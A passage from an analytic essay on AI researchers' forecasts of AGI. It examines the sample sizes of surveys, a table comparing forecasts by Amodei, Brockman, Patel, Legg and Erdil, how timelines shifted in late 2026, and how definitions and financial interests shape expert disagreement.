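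The panel of 24 who wrote the report thought AI still lacked long-term planning, continual learning and human-like memory of past events, as The Decoder notes, and had gaps in causal reasoning. Among respondents who answered the questions on reasoning, 61.8% thought at least half of the techniques needed for human-level reasoning would have to be symbolic, meaning that they manipulate explicit facts and rules. The report discusses human feedback mainly as a way to make models more factual. The panel does call it a major bottleneck, but because employing so many evaluators is expensive, not because their judgement is limited.

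The 76% figure may also come from far fewer than 475 people. Respondents chose which topics to answer, and AAAI reports that about 55% answered on reasoning and 31% on embodied AI. Several percentages in the ethics chapter, such as 58.75% and 49.38%, match a group of 160 respondents. If about 160 people also answered on AGI, the sampling error would be around seven percentage points either way. That is too small to turn the majority into a minority, but self-selection could matter more, because people with strong views on AGI were probably more likely to choose the topic. Two-thirds of the full sample worked in academia, and a fifth were students.

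A larger survey was published a year later, but its responses were collected earlier. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) analyses 4,260 responses to a survey sent to almost 100,000 people who had published AI papers. It was sent in June and July 2024, before OpenAI released its first reasoning model. O'Donovan and colleagues mainly asked about risks, benefits and responsibilities, and deliberately did not ask for forecasts. They argue that surveys which treat researchers as forecasters hide how uncertain and divided the field is. Their main example is the 2023 AI Impacts survey of 2,778 researchers. ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) gives that survey's combined forecast as a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2047.

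None of these surveys asked whether human feedback limits what AI can learn. They also came before most of the evidence from 2026, so they can't show whether AI researchers have changed their minds.

### How forecasts moved in late 2026

Individual forecasters have changed their minds. Dwarkesh Patel once gave a 60% chance of AGI by 2040, according to the Limitless Podcast. The Long Game's *Dwarkesh Patel on the World After AI's Next Leap* reports that in November 2026 he predicted AI "at least as good as the best human experts in every field" by 2030. The table lists his forecasts alongside others, but most of the forecasts are about different events.

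| Forecaster | Event | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts survey, 2023 | High-level machine intelligence | 50% by 2047 |
| Amodei, February 2026 | "Geniuses in a data center" | 90% within ten years |
| Brockman, spring 2026 | AI that can do almost any intellectual task on a computer, still with uneven abilities | Within the next couple of years |
| Patel, earlier | AGI | 60% by 2040 |
| Patel, November 2026 | AI equal to the best experts in every field | By 2030 |
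| Shane Legg, November 2026 | "Minimal AGI" | 65% before 2028 |
| Ege Erdil, November 2026 | Full automation | Median of 2040 |

Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, uses "minimal AGI" for a system that can do the kinds of cognitive task people typically can, which is much less than equalling the best expert in every field. Erdil, who helped correct the Chinchilla scaling law, was forecasting something more demanding. The two forecasts are compatible, since AI could reach Legg's standard in 2027 and Erdil's 13 years later.

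Patel's change of mind is the most informative because he had explained what he thought the barrier was. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel (2025) argued that developers were training skills into models one by one because models couldn't learn on the job. Some people expected automated AI researchers to solve that problem. Patel compared them to a shop owner who loses money on every sale and hopes to make it up in volume, because the automated researchers would themselves lack the basic ability to learn.

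Eleven months later, Patel had come close to accepting the argument he had mocked. He now thinks AI systems will soon do the research that produces the next generation of AI. Buntz quotes him in *As AI bubble talk grows, Dwarkesh Patel predicts recursive self-improvement* as saying that systems as good as the best human AI researchers are "only a couple of years away, and possibly only a couple of months away". AI's progress in mathematics was a major reason for this view. Learning from experience could still be the main barrier, but AI might remove it. After the Sutton interview, Patel had similarly told listeners of the Dwarkesh Podcast that he expected language models to reach AGI first and then build successors based on Sutton's ideas.

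Other people also shortened their timelines after a METR report in November on how much AI is speeding up AI research. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, now treats an intelligence explosion in 2027 as his baseline, according to Mowshowitz's *AI #194*. Mowshowitz thinks many people changed their forecasts too much, partly because they had changed them too little before. He also warns against treating such forecasters as discredited if 2027 turns out to be normal, because events will arrive later than even a well-calibrated forecaster's median date half the time.

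Few of these forecasts cover human feedback. Amodei's remaining doubt about unverifiable tasks comes closest, because developers depend most on human judgement for those tasks. A date alone doesn't show which barrier a forecaster has in mind. Someone who expects full automation in 2040 might think it requires more chips, a new learning algorithm or better robots.

### Definitions, interests and private information

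Some disagreements about AGI disappear once the speakers define it. Nvidia's Jensen Huang said AGI had already arrived, but R&D World explains that he meant an agent able to create a briefly popular app worth a billion dollars. He put the chance of 100,000 such agents building Nvidia at zero. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus believes AGI is achievable but doubts that large language models will get there (*Three years on, ChatGPT still isn't what it was cracked up to be*, 2025). Huang and Marcus could agree on what present models can do and still give opposite answers about AGI. AI as Normal Technology's *AGI is not a milestone* argues that no threshold of ability has special significance, so people could recognise AGI only in retrospect, which would make forecasts of it hard to score.

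Experts on both sides have a financial stake in the question. Brockman and Amodei lead companies that depend on investors' belief in current methods, while Sutton and LeCun have start-ups that need investors to doubt those methods. O'Donovan and colleagues advise scepticism towards anyone with a financial stake in the technology they are assessing. Such a stake doesn't make the claims false, and some of these people held their views long before they had a company to promote. Statements against a person's own interest, such as Brockman's admission that OpenAI's bet could miss something, deserve more weight.

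The people with the best information about unreleased models often have the largest stake. Hot Air's *How Soon Will AI Dramatically Change the Economy?* (2026) quotes Patel's account of an Anthropic employee who expected AI to beat humans at AI research within nine months. The employee claimed to have inside information but wouldn't say whether it was a new model or a test result, so outsiders can't assess the forecast. Academics are freer to explain their reasons, but most can't train a frontier model or see one before release.

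Agreement between experts is weaker evidence when they rely on the same sources. Forecasters who all shortened their timelines after one METR report don't independently confirm each other's estimates. The shared concern about continual learning is somewhat stronger evidence because it comes from people with different interests. Sutton has a company built on solving continual learning, the AAAI panel consisted largely of academics, and Millidge works on the kind of model that lacks it.
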